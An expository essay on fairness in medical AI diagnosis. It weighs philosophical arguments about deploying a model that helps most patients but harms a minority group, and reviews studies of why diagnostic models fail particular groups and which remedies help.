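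They call the resulting conflict with medical ethics "inevitable", but the mathematics does not show that it is. The limit holds only if a rare case pulls, on average, no harder than a common one. As a model masters the common cases, their pull fades, while the cases it still gets wrong keep pulling. When training settles at a minimum of the average error, the pull of the common cases and the pull of the rare ones cancel out, so they must be equal in size. This contradicts the limit unless both are zero, in which case the model may have learned to handle both kinds of case. Training sacrifices rare cases when the model cannot handle both kinds, for instance because it has seen too few rare examples or because a rare disease looks just like a common one in the data. When two diseases look the same, a sensible doctor would also start with the common one.

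Azhir and colleagues illustrate the fallacy with clinical vignettes rather than by testing a model on a dataset. In one, a healthy 23-year-old develops severe lung failure after taking an antibiotic for acne. The hospital's early-warning system, trained mostly on lung failure from infection and injury, gives no alert, but her doctors come to suspect a rare drug reaction anyway. The case shows how a model can miss an unusual patient, though she is not clearly worse off than she would have been without the system.

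#### The proposed measures

Azhir and colleagues propose that developers report a Rare Case Performance Gap, a model's performance on common cases minus its performance on rare ones. CLAI's *The Average Patient Fallacy* (2025), the same researchers' summary for general readers, gives the example of a model that is 95% accurate on typical cases and 60% accurate on rare ones, a gap of 35 points. A companion measure, the Rare-Case Calibration Error, compares a model's stated confidence on rare cases with how often it is right about them. A model with a large calibration error may mislead clinicians most about the patients for whom they need a warning.

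The performance gap in sensitivity is 0 for model X and 40 points for model Y, so it shows the difference that the average hides. It can mislead in other cases because it doesn't compare the model with current care. A model that missed 5% of A and 10% of B would have a gap of 5 points but would be better than the clinicians for both groups, while a model that missed 40% of both would have no gap but would be worse for both. *Machine learning and AI research for Patient Benefit* (2018), a list of questions for evaluating medical AI, recommends comparing a model's bias with the bias in the system it would replace. The change in each group's error rate relative to the clinicians is more useful for judging safety than the performance gap.

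To decide which rare conditions deserve monitoring, Azhir and colleagues calculate an index by multiplying 1/prevalence by a clinical utility score, which reflects factors such as the risk of death and how quickly treatment must begin. They suggest monitoring any condition whose index exceeds a threshold such as 100. The index has no upper limit as prevalence falls, so a very rare condition can pass the threshold even if its utility score is low. A condition that affects one person in 100,000, for example, would have an index of 1,000 with a utility score of only 0.01.

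They also propose training models with extra weight, λ, on errors in rare cases, while requiring performance on common cases to stay above a set baseline. This baseline protects group A but not group B. A high λ would push a model to do better on B but would not guarantee that it matched the clinicians. Requiring at least 80% sensitivity in B, the clinicians' level, would guarantee this and rule out model Y.

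Azhir and colleagues regard the choice of λ as political, and want clinicians, patients, economists and ethicists to make it together and record their reasons. They think anyone who would set λ near zero should have to justify it. They accept that some programmes, such as routine screening, should aim for the best average, but they call neglect of rare cases indefensible when the condition is life-threatening. Cancer screening is both routine and aimed at a life-threatening condition, so their principles don't settle whether a screening programme could use model Y.

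#### Evidence of group failures

*The Average Patient Fallacy* thus explains how a model could fail systematically, but measurements are needed to show that this happens. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) reports that a model did worse on ultra-rare diseases than on less rare ones, with a gap of 0.159 when every disease counted equally. The gap was nearly the same, 0.151, when the comparison included only diseases with similar numbers of cases in the data. The study could not measure how often each disease appeared in the model's training data, so rarity itself may not be the cause.

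The same study shows how an average can overstate a model's performance. The less rare category contained 1,167 cases of 81 diseases, but 405 of those cases were of one well-known disease, neurofibromatosis type 1. When every case counts equally, the score depends heavily on a few well-known diseases on which the model does well.

Clinicians probably find ultra-rare diseases harder too, so a model that does worse on those diseases than on others is not necessarily worse than clinicians. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) provides more relevant evidence because it compared an expert-level imaging model with radiologists, and found consistently larger disparities between demographic groups for the model. But a larger disparity does not establish that the model is worse than radiologists for any group. If radiologists caught 80% of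 cases in both groups and a model caught 90% in one and 85% in the other, the model would have the larger disparity and still catch more cases in both.

Other results look more like model X, including the gain across ages and breast densities in the Swedish screening trial.

### Adding up gains and losses

If all misses are equally harmful, a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total well-being they produce, would rate X and Y as equally good and both as better than the clinicians. Many philosophers object that this treats separate people as one large person, whose gains in one place can make up for losses in another. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that there is "no such thing as a sum of suffering", because no one feels the total.

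Contractualism, a theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, builds on this objection. It holds that an action is right only if the agent can justify it to each person it affects. Each person may complain only about what happens to them, and the best policy is the one whose strongest individual complaint is weakest. Rüger gives the example of choosing between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing any number of people a mild headache. A contractualist would save Ann no matter how many people would get headaches, while a utilitarian would prevent the headaches if there were enough of them.

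Model Y is a harder case because each affected patient suffers the same harm, a missed disease, whether or not the hospital deploys it. Deploying Y results in 300 more missed diseases in B, and not deploying it results in 900 more in A. When complaints are equally strong, as they are here, some contractualists choose the option that harms fewer people, which would favour Y. Rejecting sums of trivial harms is therefore not enough to rule out Y.

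Contractualists reach a different answer if they compare people's chances before the event, an approach called ex ante contractualism, whose leading defender is Johann Frick. Deploying Y raises the risk for each patient in B by 30 percentage points, while withholding it denies each patient in A a reduction of 10 points. Patients in B then have the strongest complaint, so on this view the hospital should not deploy Y for everyone.

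This approach has the awkward consequence that the number of people in A makes no difference. If A had 900,000 patients, Y would prevent 90,000 misses there and add 300 in B, yet the patients in B would still have the strongest complaint. Rüger describes how Frick faces this problem in a case about a trapped miner. The mine's owners can either rescue the miner or spend the money on safety, which would cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 future workers from 3% to 1%. Frick would rescue the miner, although the safety work would save two lives on average. With 1,000 future workers, it would save 20, and Frick concedes that his theory then goes too far and that total well-being must also count. If he is right, group B has a strong claim, but a large enough benefit to group A could outweigh it.

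Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that the principles contractualists offer either add up harms under another name or would forbid all action if people applied them to ordinary risks. For example, when a hospital reorganises its emergency department or adopts a new guideline, some kinds of patient probably do slightly worse, and the hospital could hardly change anything if each of those groups had a veto.

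Contractualists usually answer that ordinary risks are tiny for each person. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) discusses people who never fly but live under flight paths, where each faces a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of injury from falling debris. Ex ante contractualists permit air travel because a risk this small gives weaker grounds for complaint than losing air travel would. The patients in B face an extra risk of 30 in 100, so a defender of Y cannot use this answer.

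Endörfer thinks society should often permit activities that help many people and injure a few, but that it then owes the injured compensation. This would be hard to arrange for model Y. Clinicians would also have missed at least some of the 500 patients that the model misses in B, and a hospital might be unable to tell which ones. Compensation also does little for a patient who has died of an undiagnosed disease.

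#### Whether current care is the right baseline

The claim not to be made worse off depends on the starting point. Suppose a hospital already used model Y and considered going back to clinicians. Group A would then face 900 more misses and could make the same complaint that Group B makes now. A rule against making anyone worse off would therefore preserve whichever system the hospital already had.

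One answer relies on the difference between doing harm and failing to help. A hospital that replaces its clinicians with Y removes care that would have found the disease in 300 patients, while one that declines to use Y leaves group A as it was. Many doctors consider this difference very important, but utilitarians give it no weight. Another answer is to look at who is worst off instead of who has lost, as in the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which favours the arrangement that is best for the worst-off group. Judged by miss rates, that is X (14% in both groups), followed by the clinicians (20%) and then Y (50% in B).

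However, the difference principle does not always protect people from losses. Suppose clinicians missed 10% of A and 40% of B, and a model missed 15% of A and 30% of B. The model would be preferable under the principle because it would help the worst-off group, but A would be worse off and total misses would rise from 1,300 to 1,650. Otsuka (2025) criticises both Rawls and utilitarians for overlooking whether particular people are better or worse off than they could have been, in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*.

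### Consent behind ignorance of one's group

A defender of Y can try to justify it to each patient by asking what they would choose if they did not know their group. The economist John Harsanyi proposed a test of this kind, in which a person imagines an equal chance of being anyone. With an equal chance of being any of the 10,000 patients, a person has a 90% chance of being in A and a 10% chance of being in B. Their chance of a miss is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14% under Y, compared with 20% under the clinicians. Everyone would therefore choose Y over the clinicians and have no reason to prefer X to Y.

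Rawls used a thicker veil of ignorance, behind which people cannot even assign probabilities to belonging to a given group. He argued that they would choose the difference principle, which rejects Y, to protect themselves. In *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Gustafsson argues that they would reject that principle even without probabilities. What people would choose behind a veil thus depends on how much the philosopher lets them know.

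Public bodies have used reasoning close to Harsanyi's. In 2009, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 because it judged that, for each woman, the expected harms modestly outweighed the expected benefits. The Task Force relied on the ex ante Pareto principle, under which a decision-maker should choose an option if it gives every person better prospects than any alternative. *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) points out that screening would have greatly helped the women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise end up among the worst off.

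Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue against this principle with a case of two boys, Adam and Bill, who are going blind. One medicine would leave both with a considerable visual impairment, which scores 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. A second medicine would fully restore one boy's sight and leave the other boy with a severe impairment (0.65), and each boy is equally likely to be the one cured. Each boy's expected score is 0.825 with the second medicine, so a guardian who knew only the odds would choose it.

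Suppose the person giving the medicine knows that Bill will be the one to lose. She cannot justify the gamble to him by citing his guardian's consent, because the guardian consented only out of ignorance. If she does not know but could easily find out, she should find out first. In the same way, consent to a 14% risk does not justify Y to patients in B once the hospital has learned that their risk is 50%. Similarly, a hospital that could easily check its results by group should do so before relying on that consent.

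Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve extend the argument to cases where nobody can find out who will lose. The person giving the medicine knows that one boy will lose, and that she would choose the equal medicine if she knew which boy it was. They conclude that she should choose it now. Suppose a hospital knows that a model will miss half the patients in one of ten equally large groups and 10% in the others, but not which group will suffer. Every patient's risk of being missed falls to 14%. If the hospital would withdraw the model once it learned which group it was, by this principle it should not deploy the model.

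However, the principle does not determine what the hospital should do with full information. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume a decision-maker who gives extra weight to the worse off. A utilitarian with full information would still deploy Y, because it prevents 900 misses and adds 300. The argument removes consent as an independent justification for Y, but it does not resolve the disagreement about adding up gains and losses.

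#### Known and unknown groups

Philosophers also disagree about whether a loss matters more when the people who will suffer it can be identified. Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine leaves each child with an independent 0.1% risk of death. Another is certain to save 999,000 children and fail 1,000 whom doctors have identified by their genes. About 1,000 children die either way, but Frick thinks the identified children have a much stronger complaint. Model X spreads its risk evenly, like the first vaccine, while Model Y resembles the second.

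In Rüger's variant, doctors have tested the children and know that exactly 1,000 have the fatal genotype, but a computer failure has destroyed the record of which ones. By Frick's reasoning, the second vaccine is now as acceptable as the first, since each child again has a 0.1% risk as far as anyone knows. Rüger finds this implausible, because the same children would die with or without the record. Hospitals should be wary of any theory that makes deploying a model easier to justify when they have lost, or never collected, the data on who is harmed.

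Many patients cannot know which group they belong to. A person's age, sex and hospital are known on arrival, but if group B consists of people with an unusual form of the disease, only a diagnosis would reveal who is in it. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* examines this kind of problem. A doctor is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda, and has one dose of a medicine, which she can give to whoever arrives first or split between them. A full dose is worth 10 to a patient, half a dose 4 and no dose 0. If the first to arrive gets the full dose, Alice and Belinda each have an expected benefit of 5, compared with 4 if they split it. The policy is therefore better for both women when they are described by name, but worse for one of them when they are described by order of arrival, because the second to arrive gets 0 instead of 4.

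Model Y has the same feature. It cuts the chance of a miss from 20% to 14% for "the next patient with the disease" but raises it from 20% to 50% for "the next patient with the unusual form", and both descriptions may fit the same person. One solution in the paper is to call a policy better for everyone only if it is better under every description. Model Y fails this test, but X would probably fail a strict version too, because someone could describe a patient as "one whom X misses and a clinician would have caught". To accept X and reject Y, critics have to argue that some descriptions, such as a patient's ethnicity or form of disease, matter more than others.

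### Replies to the argument

Supporters of deployment can answer that the hospital also has a duty to patients in A. If it withholds Y, clinicians will miss disease in 900 people in A that the model would have caught, and the harm to them is as real as the harm to the 300 in B.

*The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024) weighs such competing claims using the philosopher Derek Parfit's priority view, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off but allows a large enough benefit to others to outweigh them. On this view, withholding Y in the example is right if a miss in B should count more than three times as much as a miss in A, and wrong if it should count less than that. A model that missed everyone in B would add 800 misses there, and the threshold would fall to 1.125 times. A person who gave patients in B even 15% more weight would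 reject that model, although it beats the clinicians on average.

A further reply is that developers can close a gap between groups by making a model worse for the better-served group without helping anyone else. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) warn against this "levelling down" in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They imagine a model that underestimates Black patients' risk of lung cancer. Its developers can reclassify some uncertain cases among Black patients from low to high risk, which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. If a gap remains, they can also reclassify some white patients from high to low risk. This second change makes the groups more equal, but its only effect on patients is that more white patients have a missed cancer. In the worked example, developers could equalise Y's miss rates by raising the rate in A to 50%, for a total of 5,000 misses.

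This problem can arise without anyone intending it. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits on non-medical data. Both toolkits narrowed the gap between groups partly by lowering performance for the better-served group. This tends to happen when developers ask for equal results with as little loss of accuracy as possible, because changing predictions for the least certain cases in both groups loses the least accuracy.

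These results are a good reason not to demand equal error rates, but the case against Y does not depend on equality, because patients in B can object that their own care has become worse, whatever happens to A. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum standards for each group instead of equal results. If the hospital set the minimum at the clinicians' 80% sensitivity, Y would fail because of its results in B, while a model that caught 95% of cases in A and 85% in B would pass. In *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025) likewise ask hospitals to weigh harms and benefits and to check that they are fairly distributed. They add that clinicians are not always accurate or unbiased either.

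Finally, the hospital could use Y for group A and keep clinicians for group B. This would produce 900 misses in A and 200 in B, or 1,100 in total. That is 300 fewer than if either model were used for everyone, and neither group does worse than before. Vandersluis and Savulescu defend this arrangement with the example of a Cambridge model that predicts the course of breast cancer. Its developers built it from the records of almost a million women and did not offer it for men, who make up about one in 100 patients. Men lost nothing, and delaying the model until it worked for them would have denied women its benefits.

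Vandersluis and Savulescu find the skin cancer case harder, because past injustice may help explain why developers have so little data on dark-skinned patients. They still favour offering a model only to light-skinned patients if it would do dark-skinned patients more harm than good, provided that developers explain the restriction and urgently gather the missing data. They acknowledge that this option could weaken companies' incentive to serve minorities at all. It also requires a hospital to tell the groups apart before diagnosis. If the hospital cannot, Vandersluis and Savulescu would delay the model until it works reasonably well for the underrepresented group, which would leave patients in A without its benefits in the meantime.

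## Why models fail particular groups of patients

Model Y is invented, but real diagnostic models also do much worse on some patients than on others. Researchers have traced these failures to several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Training a model harder on rare cases, for example, will not help if doctors recorded the wrong diagnosis for those cases.

### Rare and subtle presentations

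Training that minimises average error can sacrifice accuracy on rare presentations, as Azhir and colleagues argued. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues had already looked for this effect in hip fractures in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). A model trained on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia had an AUROC of 0.994 and caught 98.1% of 643 fractures. A radiologist then sorted the fractures by location and appearance. The model caught only 91.1% of the 81 fractures through the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0% of the 38 subtle fractures. It missed about 2% of all fractures but 10% of the subtle ones, which are probably the ones a tired doctor most needs help with. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain unlabelled subgroups on which the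 model performs differently.

Models can also fail on common conditions. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only as normal or abnormal, metal implants made up 11% of the cases and worn joints 43%, yet a model's AUROC was 0.98 for the implants and 0.76 for the worn joints. Metal is easy to see, while joint wear is subtle. The original labels marked only 60% of the worn joints as abnormal, so the model learned from many examples that were wrongly labelled normal.

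### Shortcuts

A model can also score well by detecting something that accompanies a disease instead of the disease. When air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses, doctors often insert a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. The drain shows up clearly on later X-rays.

Many developers use a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays released by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a reproduction of a well-known earlier model, trained on these X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The researchers then checked every collapsed lung in the test set and found that 80% had a drain.

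| | AUROC | Share of positive results that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All collapsed lungs | 0.87 | |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 60% |

The model ranked a random patient with an untreated collapsed lung below one without a collapsed lung 23% of the time, compared with 6% for patients whose collapsed lung was being treated with a chest drain. Patients with drains have already been diagnosed, whereas an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, so the model was weakest on the patients who stood to gain most from an alert.

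Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe the case as "quite extreme". They did not ask radiologists to read the same films, so the model may not have been worse than a radiologist on untreated patients. But a hospital that wanted a model to find new collapsed lungs would have learned little from the overall score, because four out of five of the collapsed lungs used to calculate it were already being treated.

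### Labels that repeat past under-diagnosis

In the large chest X-ray collections, software extracts the labels from radiologists' reports. If radiologists missed a disease more often in one group, the model learns from the labels to classify the missed patients as healthy. The model is usually tested against the same labels, so the test does not reveal the problem. Suppose 100 patients in a group have a disease, but radiologists recorded it in only 80. A model that flags 72 of those 80 and none of the other 20 has a measured sensitivity of 90% and a true sensitivity of 72%.

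In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of neural network on each of three American collections of chest X-rays and on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. They then measured each group's under-diagnosis rate, the share of its patients with a recorded disease whom the model labelled "no finding". In the collection from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, the only one that records ethnicity and insurance, the rate was higher for women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had even higher rates. For example, the rate was higher for Hispanic women than for white women.

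The groups in which the model missed more disease also had fewer false alarms. The model was more likely to call these patients healthy, whether or not they were ill. If it had only been less accurate for them, it would have made more errors of both kinds.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspect the cause is in the data, because other studies have found that doctors under-diagnose several of the same groups. Their experiment cannot confirm this, since they treated the recorded labels as true. A similar pattern could also arise if disease is less common in some groups. A well-calibrated model would give those groups lower risk scores on average, so a single threshold for everyone would tend to miss a larger share of their sick members and raise fewer false alarms. The model's "no finding" results were more reliable for younger patients than for older ones, which is consistent with this explanation.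 Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues still want under-diagnosis rates to be equal, because a sick person whom the model classifies as healthy is at a disadvantage whatever the cause.

The pattern also varied between hospitals. In the NIH collection, men and people over 80 had the highest rates, although the figure for the over-80s is based on very few images. The NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses its researchers are studying, so its patients are unusual.

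Some of the failures probably have more than one cause. Only about 2% of the Boston images came from people under 20. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) also points out that models trained only on adults do poorly on children, whose diseases look different.

### Cost as a proxy for need

A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. The best-known example is an algorithm that many American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Although it did not diagnose anyone, a diagnostic model could fail in the same way.

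*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's risk scores with the later health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically for the programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify.

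Nevertheless, the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The likely reasons include obstacles to getting care, less trust in the health system and unequal treatment by doctors. Black patients therefore tended to be sicker than white patients with the same predicted cost, even though the developers had left race out of the algorithm's inputs.

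To estimate the size of the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the cut-off. The simulated swaps raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new algorithms on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The algorithm trained on flare-ups was worse at predicting cost. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the algorithm trained on cost. That difference matters to an insurer trying to control costs, but not to a hospital trying to find the sickest patients. According to HealthExec, a version that predicted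 a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

### Measurements that are worse for some patients

Even a model trained on perfect labels depends on the accuracy of its input measurements. Doctors usually estimate kidney function by putting a blood test result into a formula. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* describes a version that adjusted for race and gave higher estimates for Black patients, which delayed their referral for transplants. A diagnostic model that used these estimates would overestimate the health of Black patients' kidneys.

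A model can also do worse for patients scanned on particular equipment. *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses*, a review of AI for kidney tumours, describes an MRI model that did worse on images from other manufacturers' scanners than on images from GE scanners. Patients do not choose their scanner, and most would not know that it affected their risk of a wrong diagnosis.

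More training can help a model adapt to a new scanner if the scanner's images contain the necessary information. If a measurement has lost that information, training can't recover it, and the hospital has to improve the measurement.

### Vision-language models in radiology

Newer radiology models learn from images paired with radiologists' written reports instead of from a fixed list of disease labels. Users can ask these vision-language models about findings that were never labelled in their training data. Training without labels may not remove the bias that labels introduce, because the same doctors write the reports.

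*Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (*Science Advances*, 2025) tested CheXzero, a model of this kind, on X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. On 666 images from Stanford, CheXzero matched or beat radiologists at detecting three findings, with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.94. The researchers also found that its miss rates varied more between groups of patients than the radiologists' did. They report p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶ for this result, but these seem to come from comparing 1,000 resamplings of the same 666 images, which would greatly exaggerate how certain it is.

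The larger collections provide stronger evidence that the model's error rates differ between groups, though not that it does worse than doctors. In the Boston images, the under-diagnosis rate was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. In the Spanish images, the researchers examined 48 findings that the model could detect reasonably well. Miss rates differed by more than 5 points between men and women for 31 of them, and by more than 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults for 45. Some of these gaps were measured in few patients. The largest, 100 points, was for tracheostomy tubes (breathing tubes in the neck), which appeared in only 163 images.

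CheXzero may be using demographic shortcuts. A simple classifier could identify Black patients from the model's internal representation of an X-ray with an AUROC of 0.78, whereas three radiologists given the same images did little better than chance. The model therefore has access to information about race, but its diagnoses may not depend on it. When the researchers added a patient's demographic details to the question, the gaps between groups narrowed for some findings, such as lung opacity, but not for pneumonia.

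### The way patients write

Language models work from text, so the patients they fail may share only a way of writing. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) rewrote patients' messages in ways meant to leave the medical content unchanged. Some versions added typos, extra spaces, exclamation marks, or language that was uncertain or colourful, and others swapped or removed references to gender. Typos and extra spaces represented people with limited English or little experience with computers, and uncertain language represented people with health anxiety.

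Four models, including GPT-4, answered the original and altered messages. The researchers recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or other medical resource. Language models can give different answers to the same message, so the researchers subtracted the changes they saw when they repeated a message unaltered. The table gives the remaining increases for advice about managing at home, in percentage points.

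| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed towards managing at home | Wrongly changed towards managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Average reported for all changes | 7.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported a 7 to 9% rise in advice to self-manage, but that range covers changes of advice in either direction. The actual rise was smaller, and for typos it was not statistically significant.

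Gourabathina and colleagues found that the models' overall accuracy on these messages stayed about the same, but the models advised more patients who needed care to stay home. The errors also affected some groups more than others. When the researchers inserted extra spaces, for example, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. In another test, with simulated conversations, the changes lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 7 points.

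The study relied heavily on language models, one of which wrote the changes in tone and gender and interpreted the answers. Clinicians' answers were available for only part of the data. The study also had no human comparison, so it could not show whether the same changes would affect doctors.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten physicians and five language models judged whether patients should manage at home, see a clinician or have a test. The researchers treated the majority view of three physicians on the original wording of each case as the correct answer. No physician saw more than one version of a case.

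GPT-4o was right in 91.7% of cases with the original wording, and the physicians were right in 90.5%. Rewriting the cases in colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model, by 15.9. The rewriting might have changed the medical content as well as the style, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same.

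| | Average change in accuracy after rewriting, in points |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

This second analysis favours the physicians, because the researchers kept only cases in which most physicians gave the same answer to both versions. It is still useful for comparing the models. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, was among the least accurate on the original cases but changed least between versions. A hospital that chose a model by its accuracy on tidy text could therefore choose one that performs poorly on real messages.

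The two studies found errors in opposite directions. In the 2025 study, rewriting led the models to recommend too little care. In the 2026 study, most models recommended more unnecessary care than the physicians did, and rewriting often made this worse. The studies used different models and partly different cases. Together they are good evidence that wording affects a model's advice, but they do not show whether a badly written message will lead to too much care or too little. All the models in both studies are well behind today's best, which may be more consistent.

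### Remedies and their cost

Reweighting makes errors in a small group count for more during training, as Azhir and colleagues proposed for rare cases. If group A has 9,000 patients and group B has 1,000, giving the two groups equal weight makes each patient in B count nine times as much as a patient in A. Another method trains for the worst group, by minimising

max(R₁, R₂, …, Rₖ)

where R is the average training error within a group. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes a method called GroupDRO as the standard version.

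Suppose a developer can build model Y, which misses 10% of patients in group A and 50% in group B, or model Z, which misses 18% in both. Ordinary training would favour Y because it misses 1,400 patients overall, compared with 1,800 for Z. Training for the worst group would favour Z because its highest miss rate is 18%, compared with 50% for Y. Z misses 400 more patients overall than Y, but it does better in both groups than the clinicians, who miss 20%. If the developer could build model X, which misses 14% in both groups, training for the worst group would favour it over Z, and it would miss the same number of patients overall as Y.

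Both outcomes appear in real results. *Fairness Beyond Demographics* (Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on two collections of skin images and one of mammograms, with patients grouped by age, sex or skin type. The table shows the average results.

| Training method | Overall AUROC | AUROC in the worst group | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.878 | 0.821 | 0.105 |
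| Reweighting groups (FIS) | 0.881 | 0.821 | 0.102 |
| Emphasising hard cases (FEBS) | 0.873 | 0.825 | 0.094 |
| Making the model's representation less dependent on the group (FaMI) | 0.858 | 0.811 | 0.095 |
| Training an expert model for each group, then combining them (FairDi) | 0.901 | 0.851 | 0.082 |
| FairDi, with groups based on the images' appearance | 0.905 | 0.869 | 0.067 |

FairDi improved both the average result and the worst group's result, so improving fairness need not reduce accuracy. FaMI narrowed the gap between groups but made both results worse, an example of the levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues warned about. The best results came when a program grouped the images by appearance, without using demographic labels.

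AUROC can also miss the drawbacks of making a model fairer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied fairness in radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. Their preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), found that corrective methods could narrow the gaps between groups with little loss of AUROC. However, the fairer models' positive results tended to be correct less often, and their calibration tended to differ more between groups, so a stated risk of 20% might be accurate for one group and misleading for another.

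A simpler remedy is to keep the model unchanged and use a different threshold for each group. This trades missed diseases against false alarms without making the model better at telling sick people from healthy ones. In the collapsed-lung example, a hospital could use a lower threshold for films without a drain, but that threshold would also apply to almost all healthy people, because they rarely have a drain.

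Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues list further problems with separate thresholds. The hospital must know each patient's group, and ethnic categories have unclear boundaries. The categories of sex, age, ethnicity and insurance in their Boston data make 180 combinations, many with too few patients to set a reliable threshold. Equalising both missed diseases and false alarms may require developers to make some predictions at random, which deliberately worsens the model for one group. If a disease is more common in one group than another, no imperfect model can give both groups the same miss rate, the same false-alarm rate and equally reliable negative results.

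None of these methods corrects a faulty label. If the records describe sick women as healthy, training the model to improve on its worst-performing group will only teach it to reproduce those records more faithfully. Obermeyer and colleagues made progress on the cost algorithm because they changed what it predicted.

### Fairness at a new hospital

A model with equal error rates for two groups at one hospital may have unequal rates at another. If moving to a new hospital changes one group's error rate more than the other's, the gap between them changes by the difference. Suppose developers have brought a model's miss rate to 15% in both groups on their own data. If a new hospital's scanners raise it to 18% in one group and 30% in the other, the gap becomes 12 points.

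*Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* gives an example of such a change. It compares CheXzero with an older type of model trained on disease labels. On the Boston test images, the two had almost the same AUROC for "no finding", but CheXzero had smaller gaps between groups. On the four outside collections, the older model generally had the smaller gaps. A hospital that chose CheXzero for its fairness in the Boston results could therefore have ended up with the less fair model.

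Masroor and colleagues measured improvements on images held back from the same collections used for training. Their results show that a method can help a disadvantaged group without harming others, but not that the benefit would carry over to another hospital.

### Clinicians' own disparities

Supporters of deployment can reply that doctors fail particular groups too. Human under-diagnosis may have distorted the X-ray labels. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues cite studies in which doctors under-diagnosed women, poorer patients and Black patients, including one that found chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung disease, goes undiagnosed more often in Black patients than in white ones. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Those with a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care.

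The evidence does not show whether doctors or models are generally fairer, because studies of under-diagnosis by doctors rarely test a model on the same cases. In direct comparisons, the radiologists' miss rates varied less between groups than CheXzero's, and the physicians in *Sense and Sensitivity* were less affected than the models by changes in gender or tone. But those physicians were reading text, so the test might not detect bias in doctors who treat patients differently because of their accent or appearance.

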